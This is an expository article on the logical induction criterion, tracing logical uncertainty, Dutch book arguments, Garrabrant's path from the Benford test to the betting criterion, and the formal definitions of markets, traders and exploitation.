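# The Logical Induction Criterion as a Case of Criterion-First Algorithm Design

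## Probabilities for unproved mathematics, and the lack of a standard

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published it in 2016. Its central requirement, the logical induction criterion, is roughly that nobody who chooses bets by an efficient procedure and risks only a limited loss should be able to win an unlimited amount by betting against the reasoner's probabilities. The researchers settled on this requirement before they had an algorithm that met it. Their field had produced proposals for decades but had no agreed way of judging them.

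Logical uncertainty concerns statements whose truth is already fixed by known axioms or programs, but which the reasoner has not had time to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer whose program is known to show how this differs from uncertainty about the physical world. An observer may be unsure of the computer's output because the input depends on a coin toss that she did not see, and no amount of thinking will tell her how the coin landed. Or she may be unsure because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and she has not done the calculation. The second case is logical uncertainty, which she can resolve by thinking for longer.

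### Why probability theory leaves no room for the digit

Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. Then "1+1=2" implies φ, because anything implies a mathematical truth. Under the laws of probability, a statement cannot be more probable than anything it implies. A reasoner who obeys these laws must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950.

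The condition that does the damage is coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability and logic together. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define it relative to a theory T, for instance Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent if it gives every theorem of T probability 1 and if, whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true,

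P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and not-ψ exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not-ψ) is the probability of "φ or not-ψ" and cannot exceed 1. Since P(not-ψ) = 1 − P(ψ), it follows that P(φ) ≤ P(ψ), which is the rule about implication.

These conditions are severe in arithmetic. If a program halts, the record of its run amounts to a proof of what it printed, so a coherent P gives probability 1 to the correct output of every program that halts. A coherent reasoner can be uncertain only about sentences that T neither proves nor refutes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as the state of knowledge of someone who could think forever. No program can compute such a P, because it would have to separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do.

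The Dutch book argument is a well-known case for requiring coherence, though one could object that coherence is too much to ask. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the reasoner's stated odds, that together guarantee her a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (Vineberg 2016) gives the example of someone who assigns probability 0.51 to a statement S and 0.51 to its negation. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is true and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is false. Exactly one ticket will win, so she spends $1.02 to receive $1 and loses two cents either way. Bruno de Finetti used this kind of argument as a foundation for probability theory in 1937. Frank Ramsey had raised the point earlier, though only in passing according to Vineberg, and philosophers still dispute exactly what he meant it to show.

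In the case of the digit, suppose the reasoner gives φ a probability of 10% and so will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket worth $1 if φ is true. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit buys the ticket if φ is true, gaining 90 cents, and sells it if φ is false, gaining 10 cents. His profit is certain because the digit is the same in every consistent state of affairs. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. To be safe from every Dutch book, she must be logically omniscient, that is, already certain of every logical consequence of what she knows.

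The argument can be read more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists versions of the axiom on certainty that cover all necessary truths, all logical truths, or only the truths of propositional logic, which hold by virtue of "and", "or" and "not" alone. The narrowest version does not require certainty about φ, because whether φ is true depends on arithmetic, but the argument then puts no constraint on what anyone should believe about φ. Ian Hacking in 1967, and later Eells, called for a standard between this one and the broad reading, which requires omniscience.

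Others proposed applying the rule about implication only after the reasoner has proved the implication. This removes the absurdity but doesn't settle what probability she should assign before the proof. Requiring coherence only of the beliefs she converges to in the limit doesn't help much either. For example, she could assign 100% both to the claim that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and to the claim that it outputs 1 on input 7, correct herself once the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. Her probabilities would be worthless until the program finished, which is the only period when they could have been useful.

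### Seventeen requirements

In a January 2015 report, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet existed (abstract in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). Garrabrant and colleagues add that it was not even clear what a satisfactory theory would look like. Researchers therefore listed desiderata, properties that intuitively seem necessary for a good reasoner, and studied how they fitted together. The 2016 paper collects seventeen desiderata, which fall into five kinds.

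| Kind | Desiderata | What they ask of the reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | Computable approximability | An algorithm produces the probabilities and refines them over time |
| Consistency | Coherence in the limit; approximate coherence; approximate Bayesianism; approximate inexploitability; answers to counterpossible questions | Beliefs respect logic eventually and roughly respect it on the way; conditional probabilities behave sensibly; nobody can run a Dutch book in practice; impossible suppositions get reasonable answers |
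| Statistics and evidence | Learning of statistical patterns; calibration; non-dogmatism; uniform non-dogmatism; universal inductivity; Gaifman inductivity; use of old evidence | Beliefs match observed frequencies, avoid certainty without proof, generalise from examples, and give a new theory credit for explaining old facts |
| Self-knowledge | Introspection; self-trust | The reasoner knows what she believes and expects her later beliefs to be better |
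| Efficiency | Efficiency; decision rationality | The algorithm runs fast enough to use and spends its effort on the questions that matter for a decision |

The items come from people with different purposes. Leonard Savage, writing in 1967, was concerned with statistical patterns. For example, someone with no shortcut for calculating late digits of π should give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. Introspection comes from Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work on the logic of knowledge. The requirement about old evidence comes from philosophers of science. Astronomers had known of an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, yet it still counted strongly in favour of his theory. A perfect Bayesian has already used all her evidence, so she cannot raise the probability of a new theory because it explains something she already knew.

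The properties on the list also differ in how exact and how convincing they are. Uniform non-dogmatism is already close to a theorem. For any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, it requires a probability above zero that all the axioms are true together, even if there are infinitely many. The π example seems much simpler but is hard to state formally, because it requires a definition of when a sequence of digits has no usable pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that introspection is desirable at all, because if knowing something requires knowing that one knows it, the regress has no obvious stopping point. The list also doesn't rank the properties, so it gives no grounds for choosing between an algorithm that is well calibrated and one that trusts its future self.

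In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the shorter version of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list only the first twelve desiderata, which are the ones they claim to satisfy. The longer list is a better guide to what people had wanted.

### A list that no algorithm can satisfy

The items on a list may also contradict one another, which is a worse problem than vagueness. Here the conflict comes from Gaifman inductivity, named after the logician Haim Gaifman. It concerns Π₁ sentences, which have the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a finite calculation can check ψ for any particular x. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Gaifman inductivity requires a reasoner's confidence in a true Π₁ sentence to approach certainty as the set of examples she has seen grows towards including them all.

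This is hard to object to on its face, and Marcus Hutter and three co-authors gave it a central place. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, began from a wish-list whose last item was the confirmation of universal hypotheses, and looked for a prior, a probability assignment to hold before any evidence arrives, that would satisfy all of it. Their analysis of confirmation is short. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of "for every x, ψ(x)" given the first n instances is

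P(for every x, ψ(x)) / P(ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

This ratio tends to 1 exactly when the numerator is positive and the denominator converges to it. So the prior must give the universal claim positive probability, and it must give zero probability to the claim being false while all its instances hold. Hutter and colleagues proved that there are priors with all the properties they wanted, and ended with some thoughts on how autonomous agents might approximate one.

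At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin of Princeton and Abram Demski of the University of Southern California found a limitation of computable probabilities that converge to 1 on true Π₁ sentences and have some plausible coherence properties. According to their abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), such probabilities must give arbitrarily low limiting values to some short, true Π₂ sentences. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that…", such as the claim that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes. A reasoner who learns to trust simple generalisations in this way ends up disbelieving some true ones that are only a little more complicated.

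In the terms of the 2016 list, computable approximability, non-dogmatism, Gaifman inductivity and a very weak form of coherence in the limit cannot all hold. Full coherence in the limit is incompatible with computable approximability and Gaifman inductivity even without non-dogmatism. To sketch why, suppose that an algorithm's probabilities converge to a limit that is coherent and Gaifman inductive.

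1. Every instance of a true Π₁ sentence is a finite calculation, so the reasoner eventually sees them all and the limit gives the sentence probability 1. The limit is therefore coherent with respect to a stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus every true Π₁ sentence.
2. Imagine a machine with an oracle, a device that correctly answers any question about whether a program halts. The machine could use it to find out when the algorithm's successive guesses had settled to within a given margin, and so could compute the limit as closely as it liked.
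3. It could then separate the sentences that the stronger theory proves, which have probability 1, from those that it refutes, which have probability 0. Gödel's incompleteness argument, in the sharper form due to J. B. Rosser, carries over to machines with this oracle and rules the separation out.

As a result, no program, however long it ran, would converge on the values of Hutter and colleagues' prior, though their existence proofs stand. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study the Gaifman condition for sentences of every complexity, as in Hutter's work, rather than for Π₁ sentences alone. They show that over Peano arithmetic, any coherent P that satisfies this full condition assigns 1 to every sentence true of the ordinary whole numbers and 0 to every false one. The proof works from simple sentences to complex ones. Peano arithmetic already proves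 the true sentences that merely assert the existence of a number with some checkable property, and the Gaifman condition then extends the result to sentences with each added "for every" or "there is". Such a P expresses no uncertainty about arithmetic, and by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no formula of arithmetic can define it.

Without the Gaifman condition, Mercier and colleagues do obtain coherent probabilities that a program can approach in the limit. They find this unsatisfactory because no one knows at any finite stage how close the current value is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. These philosophers, who work on inductive logic rather than computer reasoning, are making the same complaint about coherence in the limit.

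So at least one property on the list had to be dropped, and the list provided no basis for choosing which. Garrabrant and colleagues kept computability, coherence and non-dogmatism, and dropped Gaifman inductivity.

### Stating the criterion first

In a field without a standard, a common approach is to propose a plausible algorithm and then examine it. Demski's 2012 work roughly follows this approach. He required each stage of the approximation to give probability 1 to every theorem with a sufficiently short proof, and obtained probabilities that converge to a coherent limit. Garrabrant and colleagues later pointed out that an approximation meeting this requirement could still assign a theorem arbitrary probabilities until its proof was found. To call this a defect, one must already have decided that probabilities should be reasonable before a proof is found, how reasonable they should be,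 and for which sentences. One cannot make these decisions by examining an algorithm.

Another way is to work through a checklist of desired properties. In 2016 the MIRI team was trying to achieve two of them: respect for provable relations between claims, and sensible frequencies for things like the digits of π. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that the team could achieve each property separately but found it difficult to achieve both at once. A method designed to satisfy one property on the list may not be compatible with the next.

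Criterion-first design means stating precisely what a successful algorithm must achieve before looking for one that does. The boundary between this and a checklist is blurred. Hutter and colleagues turned their wish-list into exact technical requirements before they constructed anything, and one could call the result a criterion in several parts. But a checklist treats each desideratum as a separate specification, to be met by separate effort. When there is a single criterion, the other desiderata test whether it captures good reasoning. If it does, they should follow from it as theorems, and any that don't are a reason to doubt it. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of the seventeen desiderata, computable approximability and approximate inexploitability.

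MIRI had defended this style of work before it had the result. *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) divides the open problems of artificial intelligence into those that researchers can solve in principle but not yet in practice, and those that they could not solve even with unlimited computing power. The institute chose to work on the second kind, and the essay includes logical uncertainty among its examples. Its wider motive was safety. MIRI held that testing alone would not justify confidence in a machine more capable than its designers, who would also need to understand why the machine worked.

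The essay's main illustration is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the one before. Claude Shannon answered him in 1950 by describing how a program could search the tree of possible games and play perfectly, given enough time. Programs that beat champions came decades later, and they never searched the full tree. The essay's point is that someone who, like Poe, lacked the idea of a game tree was not ready to write even a practical program. Before a formal understanding exists, MIRI argues, "we can't be quite sure what the problem is," so researchers may miss holes in their reasoning and may be unable to tell whether they are making progress. The purpose of solving a problem in principle is to find the concepts, even if nobody ever runs the resulting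 algorithm.

This is a good defence of solving a problem in principle before solving it efficiently, but a weaker defence of stating a criterion before finding an algorithm. In the chess example, Poe and Shannon both knew exactly what winning a game was, although Poe had no procedure for doing it. Work on logical uncertainty lacked the equivalent of the rules. The essay's other precedent, Andrey Kolmogorov's formal foundation for probability theory, fits much better because it supplied conditions that any probability assignment must meet and no method for choosing one. According to the essay, however, philosophers and mathematicians had spent hundreds of years before Kolmogorov reasoning themselves into paradoxes over the same notions, so the precedent gives little reason to expect that people who look for a good criterion will find one quickly.

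## From the Benford test to a betting criterion, 2013 to 2016

Garrabrant took more than two and a half years to reach his criterion, and he started by looking for an algorithm. His account, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, begins in June 2013, when he was thinking about how to combine different probabilities for the same event. A reasoner faces this problem in logic whenever she gives two sentences different probabilities and then discovers that they are equivalent. By December he had proposed repeatedly finding sets of sentences whose probabilities should add up to one but did not, and shifting the probabilities accordingly. He conjectured that the process converged but had no proof.

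He described the proposal to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local meet-up for readers of *Less Wrong*, a web forum about rationality. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem. He thought the idea was either wrong or equivalent to his own, and Garrabrant's later verdict is that Demski was right and had the better proposal. They spent some months trying to prove the conjecture anyway, and in April 2014 they started a study group linked to MIRI. They gave up when they noticed that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability of B. Ordinary conditional probability never behaves like this. Since B entails "A implies B",

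P(B, given that A implies B) = P(B) / P(A implies B),

which cannot be less than P(B). Garrabrant and Demski had built a procedure first and examined it afterwards, and they had no stated requirement that would have exposed the flaw sooner.

### The Benford test

In August 2014 the two of them visited MIRI, where they discussed giving probability 1/10 to the claim that a sufficiently late digit of π is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant gave the study group a new project, which he called the Benford test. On day n an algorithm would run for a limited time and then give a probability to the nth sentence in a list of all sentences. If no sufficiently fast program could distinguish the truth values of some of these sentences from random, the algorithm's probabilities for them should converge to the right frequency.

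*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) uses a rapidly growing sequence of numbers written 3↑ⁿ3. Here 3↑¹k means 3 to the power k, and each further arrow repeats the previous operation. The first number is 27, and the second is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of powers of 3 that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high, and probably no one will ever know its first digit.

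A good guess is still possible because every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and the first digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, which gives the digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The first digit of 3 to the power k depends only on the fractional part of k × log₁₀3, and is 1 whenever that part is below log₁₀2. These fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k increases, so the fraction of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 is log₁₀2, or about 30.1%. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" converges to log₁₀2 as n grows.

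Anyone could pass this test by writing 0.30103 into the program, so the paper also defines a generalised test. The definition has to say what it means for a set S of sentences to look like tosses of a coin that comes up "true" with probability p. Each sentence in S must be provable or refutable, and a fast program must be able to recognise the members of S. Now let W be any other fast program, k(W) bits long, that picks out some of the sentences in S, and let r be the proportion of true sentences among the first m that it picks. The set is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 upwards,

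|r − p| < c × k(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

In other words, no short, fast program can select a part of S in which the frequency of truth is noticeably different from p. The bound shrinks slowly enough that genuine coin tosses would almost surely satisfy it for some c. An algorithm passes the generalised test if its probabilities converge to p on every irreducible pattern. The sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 are only conjectured to form such a pattern, because the theorem about powers of 3 covers the full sequence of powers, and this sequence skips nearly all of them.

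The group spent about six months without finding anything that passed. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm, which he calls "really hacky and ugly", and became a MIRI contractor to turn it into a paper. To assign a probability to the Nth sentence, the published algorithm tries each value P from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/N. For each pair of short programs, X and Y, that both accept the sentence, it looks at the earlier sentences that both accept and that it has had time to settle, and calculates the proportion that are true. The pair's score is the length of X or a measure of how far this proportion is from P, whichever is larger. The measure increases with the number of these earlier sentences and decreases with the length of Y. For each P, the algorithm finds the lowest score any X gets against each Y, then takes the highest of these scores. It outputs the P for which this result is lowest.

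The proof that this works is short. Let Z be the program that recognises an irreducible pattern with probability p.

1. If P is close to p, choosing Z as X keeps the score below a fixed bound for every Y, because no Y can select a part of the pattern with a very different frequency.
2. If P is not close to p, choosing Z as Y pushes the score above any bound as N grows. A short X can only select sentences from the same pattern, where the proportion of truths is near p and so far from P, and a long X has a high score because of its length.

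A P near p therefore gets the lowest score. Garrabrant understandably found the method ugly, since it compares a program's length in bits directly with a statistical discrepancy.

### Two algorithms with different virtues

Around May 2015 Garrabrant noticed a more serious problem. His algorithm gives each sentence in the list a single probability and never revises it. To test whether it settles on a value for a sentence ψ, one has to compare the probabilities it gives to ψ, not-not-ψ, not-not-not-not-ψ and so on, which are all equivalent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these probabilities converge to 1 if ψ is provable and to 0 if it is refutable. If ψ is neither, they could not determine whether the probabilities converge.

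Demski's prior, the 2012 proposal, does converge. In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues give in *Inductive Coherence*, one starts with the axioms of a theory T and repeatedly draws random computer programs, with shorter programs more likely. One treats each program's output as a list of claims, adding them if they are consistent with everything accepted so far and discarding the program otherwise. If this process continues forever, it almost surely yields a complete and consistent extension of T, which contains every sentence or its negation. The prior probability of φ is the chance that the extension contains φ. These probabilities are coherent because every possible extension is consistent, and any φ that T does not refute has a positive probability because some program outputs φ alone. No program can carry out the whole process, but longer and longer searches for contradictions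 can approximate it.

Demski's prior lacked the statistical behaviour. Garrabrant now had one algorithm that did well on random-looking sentences and another that converged to a coherent limit, and he set out to find one that did both. He hoped that a joint requirement would rule out methods as contrived as his first one. The Benford paper, which appeared in October 2015, ends with the open question of whether a machine can do both, by passing the generalised test and also converging, on every sentence, to the value of some coherent function.

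At a MIRI summer programme in July 2015 he set an intermediate target, inductive coherence, which strengthens coherence in the limit by asking for good behaviour on the way there. Call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can write down its nth member in time polynomial in n, and let Mₙ(φ) be the probability of φ at stage n. An approximation is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

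1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If φ₁, φ₂, … is quickly computable and T proves that each sentence implies the next, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
3. If three sequences φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ are quickly computable and T proves, for each n, that exactly one of the three sentences is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

Most of the definition's strength comes from the third condition. If every φₙ is a theorem and ψₙ and χₙ are both contradictions, then exactly one of the three sentences is true. The probabilities of the two contradictions tend to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) must tend to 1. The reasoner must therefore be nearly certain of φₙ by stage n, even though the shortest proofs of these theorems may grow faster than exponentially with n and she may be nowhere near a proof. Coherence in the limit also follows, because a sequence that repeats one sentence forever is quickly computable.

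A couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified form of Demski's prior meets all three conditions. Stage n of her algorithm draws 2ⁿ random programs and runs each for 2ⁿ steps. A program that lists the theorems φ₁, φ₂, … has a fixed length, so for large n the sample almost certainly includes it, and the algorithm has run long enough to find the contradictions in any earlier programs that conflict with it. The algorithm then accepts φₙ because the program lists it, without having found a proof. Its consistency check is also stricter than a plain search for contradictions. If the check would reject both φ and not-φ as additions to a set of sentences, it rejects the set itself. Once both φ and not-φ have appeared in the sample, the algorithm therefore accepts exactly one of them.

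Garrabrant and colleagues point out, however, that inductive coherence gives no reason to expect sensible frequencies for things like the digits of π.

### Forecasters that may abstain

In November 2015 Garrabrant returned to the Benford test with a much cleaner algorithm based on "sleeping experts", a machine learning technique. The algorithm combines the predictions of many hypotheses, which don't all have to make a prediction every day. This suits mathematics, where a simple rule may work for one kind of sentence and be useless for another. For example, a hypothesis that gives good odds on the digits of π need not make any predictions about which programs halt.

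Around December he devised a stronger version of the test, which this algorithm failed, and in January 2016 he found an algorithm that passed, using a lemma that his MIRI colleague Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose. The history does not define the stronger test. The paper they began writing is very probably *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), since its authors, date and use of abstaining forecasters fit.

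That paper addresses a problem caused by delay. Someone who predicts the results of larger and larger computations must make many predictions before she learns whether the first was right. The paper illustrates the problem with a series of fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on. They see each coin's result only after making all their predictions about it. The right forecast is always 50%, which gives a loss of 1/4 per prediction when loss is measured by squared error. A "gambler" who always forecasts heads with certainty has a loss of 0 or 1 per prediction. Suppose the fourth coin lands heads. The gambler's total loss over 1,111 predictions is then at most 111, even if she was wrong about every earlier coin, while the sensible forecaster's is about 278. Each new coin outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so the gambler repeatedly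 overtakes the sensible forecaster by luck. If a second gambler always forecasts tails, no method can keep its average loss close to that of the best forecaster.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, avoids this by comparing two forecasters only on a sequence of predictions in which each was made after the previous one's result was known. Each coin then counts once, however many times the forecasters predicted it. EvOp follows the forecaster with the best worst-case score against its rivals. If any forecaster makes the best possible predictions on some subsequence, EvOp's predictions there converge to the same performance. The guarantee is narrow because it requires an optimal forecaster, and the paper proves it only for outcomes that are genuinely random. Convergence may also be extremely slow, and the paper says that calling the bounds weak "is an understatement." It gives no reason to expect EvOp's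 probabilities for a statement and its negation to sum to roughly 1. So in January 2016 the statistical work and the work on coherence were still separate.

### One condition for both failures

While walking to work in February 2016, Garrabrant noticed that the Benford test and coherence in the limit could both be understood through betting. The gambler in this picture starts with finite wealth, sees the reasoner's probabilities each day, and can bet at those odds whenever she likes. One type of gambler can win without limit if the reasoner fails the Benford test, and another type can if the reasoner is not coherent in the limit. A sequence of probabilities that no such gambler can beat must therefore pass the test and be coherent in the limit.

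The gambler can exploit incoherent prices through arbitrage alone, buying and selling so that the price difference is a safe profit. *Logical Induction* by Garrabrant and colleagues describes the trades. Suppose the price of a ticket worth $1 if φ is true keeps moving between 40 and 60 cents. The gambler buys at 40, sells at 60 and gains 20 cents each time, without needing to know whether φ is true. Or suppose φ and ψ exclude each other, and the prices settle at 30 cents for each and 70 cents for "φ or ψ". Every day, she can buy both single tickets, sell the combined one and keep 10 cents. This profit is safe because the combined ticket always pays exactly as much as the two single tickets together.

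The gambler who profits from a failed Benford test can still lose individual bets. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing sentences about first digits at 50 cents when only about 30% of them are true. The gambler sells a ticket on one sentence, waits until it is settled, and then bets on another. If she stakes a tenth of her wealth each time, she multiplies it by 1.1 when the sentence is false and by 0.9 when it is true. After 100 sentences, of which 30 are true, she has about 33 times her starting wealth. Requiring that starting wealth to be finite excludes the gambler in the coin example, who would need to survive losses that grow about tenfold with every coin.

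Garrabrant told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office about the idea. A market that takes its gamblers' bets into account when setting prices faces a circularity, because those bets also depend on the prices. Taylor was the first to suggest requiring bets to vary continuously with prices, which was familiar from MIRI's earlier work on self-reference. By the end of the day, she and Garrabrant had shown that there is a market that no continuous gambler can beat, and that continuous gamblers are enough to enforce both the Benford test and a coherent limit. This first version already had nearly all the properties in the final paper, so the next six months went mostly into cleaning up the theory. In the slides for Andrew Critch's presentation on 6 August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues called the standard the "Garrabrant induction criterion".

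The papers from that spring do not mention the discovery. *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delays both date from April 2016, two months after it, yet *Inductive Coherence* still says it is unclear how to reconcile its framework with the Benford work. Garrabrant's *History* suggests a reason: for much of this period, the team had not decided whether to make logical induction public. These papers are therefore better evidence of what the researchers knew in January than in April.

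### Hacking and Eells

The idea of weakening the Dutch book condition was almost fifty years old by then. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of his 1967 paper, opens with a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. The standard theory requires her to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize is worth. Hacking's solution was to judge people relative to what they know. A person has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it is a logical truth, and a Dutch book shows that she is irrational only if she would lose in every case that her own knowledge leaves open. Losing to a bookmaker who has secretly calculated the digit therefore doesn't show that she is irrational.

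This condition is very weak, however. Someone could give each late digit of π a 90% chance of being a 7, see thousands of those digits computed, and keep betting the same way. She would meet Hacking's condition every time, because no single bet is a certain loss given what she knows when she makes it. Her mistake shows only over the whole series of bets, and the gambler in the 2016 criterion profits from such a series.

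Ellery Eells criticised Hacking's solution in 1990 and, according to Garrabrant and colleagues, named further properties that a good reasoner should have, some of which logical inductors turned out to satisfy. Hacking and Eells both hoped that a reasoner who was approximately safe from Dutch books would also reason well, but neither had a precise definition of "approximately" from which good reasoning followed. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one in 2016 by limiting how much computing the bookmaker may do. They credit part of the inspiration to Scott Aaronson, who had argued in 2013 that computational complexity theory must matter to logical uncertainty.

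It is unclear whether Hacking and Eells influenced the discovery itself. The 2016 paper describes Dutch book arguments as a key inspiration, but Garrabrant's *History* does not mention them. A commenter on it asked how much these arguments had contributed, because the betting idea seemed to come from nowhere. The reply was that they were probably very or even crucially important, but it is worded as a prediction rather than a memory.

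### Whether the criterion came first

The dates in the history give the following order.

| Requirement | When Garrabrant stated it | When an algorithm met it |
|---|---|---|
| Benford test | Soon after August 2014 | March 2015 |
| Benford test together with a coherent limit | About May 2015 | February 2016 |
| Inductive coherence | July 2015 | A couple of months later |
| Stronger Benford test | About December 2015 | January 2016 |
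| No gambler with finite wealth wins without bound | February 2016 | The same day |

Garrabrant wrote this account from memory. He admits he is unsure when in 2013 and 2014 he worked out each part, and a reader corrected the date of the February 2016 entry. But the question published in October 2015 independently confirms that the joint goal came before any algorithm that met it.

The final criterion, which requires that no gambler can beat the algorithm, therefore did come before the algorithm, but only by hours. The long searches were for algorithms that met narrower requirements. Those requirements came before their algorithms by months in most cases, and by a few weeks for the stronger Benford test.

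Those algorithms affected what Garrabrant asked for next. He added convergence to his goals because he saw that his algorithm that passed the Benford test might not converge. He made the Benford test harder after finding a clean algorithm that passed the original. The gambler, who bets only when she wants to, closely resembles the sleeping expert, which predicts only when it has something to offer, and Garrabrant describes the sleeping-experts method as close to what happens in logical induction. He found the betting condition by asking what two requirements had in common when he already had an algorithm for each, rather than by deriving it from general principles about rationality and then looking for a way to satisfy it.

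## What the criterion says, clause by clause

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, states the criterion in one sentence: no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. Nearly every word has a technical meaning, which Garrabrant and colleagues built up in 2016 through a chain of definitions.

### Prices, proofs and worlds

A pricing is a computable function from the sentences of a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, to the rational numbers between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, then on day n anyone can buy or sell a share in φ for 75 cents, and the share is worth $1 if φ is true. The price is also the probability that the reasoner gives φ on that day. The definition puts no other condition on the prices, so φ and not-φ can both cost 90 cents.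 Coherence in the limit is a consequence of the criterion, not part of the definition of a market.

The reasoner has to commit to explicit prices because it is otherwise hard to say what she knows. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long sum of ones is even. To separate what a reasoner already believes from what she could work out, Garrabrant and colleagues look only at the prices she has produced by day n.

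A deductive process is a computable sequence D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ … of finite sets of sentences. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Such a process can be pictured as a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database.

A world W gives every sentence the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). It is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and gives the value 1 to every sentence in Dₙ. The set of worlds plausible on day n is written PC(Dₙ), for "propositionally consistent". A plausible world need not respect the meaning of "for every" or "there is", because the definition treats a sentence such as "there is an x such that…" as a single block. Some plausible worlds are therefore mathematically impossible. Until the deductive process has produced enough to settle 1+1=2, that sentence is false in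 some plausible world. The set shrinks as proofs arrive, but if a theory neither proves nor refutes φ, worlds where φ is true and worlds where φ is false both remain plausible forever.

### Orders and traders

An order to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ, at prices of 40 and 30 cents, costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents. The full record of the trade is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ, which includes the cash. A trading strategy for day n has the same form, except that the quantities may depend on the prices:

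T = ξ₁(φ₁ − p₁) + … + ξₖ(φₖ − pₖ).

Here pᵢ is the price of φᵢ on day n, and ξᵢ is the number of shares to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. Each ξᵢ is a formula that may refer to any price up to and including day n. It may use rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the expression 1/max(1, x), a form of division that can never divide by zero. For example, the formula

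max(0, price of φ on day 6 − price of ψ on day 7)

gives an order for 0.3 shares if the two prices are 50 and 20 cents, and for none if ψ is the dearer. Formulas of this kind are always continuous, which the proof that a suitable market exists will need.

The value of a trade in a world W is the result of replacing each φᵢ with W(φᵢ). Every trade is worth zero at the market's prices, because each term becomes pᵢ − pᵢ. A trader can therefore profit only where the values in plausible worlds differ from the prices.

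A trader is a sequence T₁, T₂, T₃, … with one strategy for each day. Each strategy is a formula that determines the day's order from the day's prices. A trader is "efficiently computable" in the same sense that a sequence of sentences is "quickly computable": some program writes down the nth member in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The trader can therefore spend a little longer computing its strategy each day. It may also sell shares it doesn't own and go deeply into debt.

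### Exploitation

Write Tᵢ(P) for the trade that results when the strategy Tᵢ meets the market's prices. A trader exploits the market relative to a deductive process D if the set

{ W(T₁(P) + T₂(P) + … + Tₙ(P)) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is in PC(Dₙ) }

is bounded below but not bounded above. Each member of the set is the trader's net worth on some day, counting both cash and shares, according to a world that was plausible on that day. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to D if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to D. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor over D.

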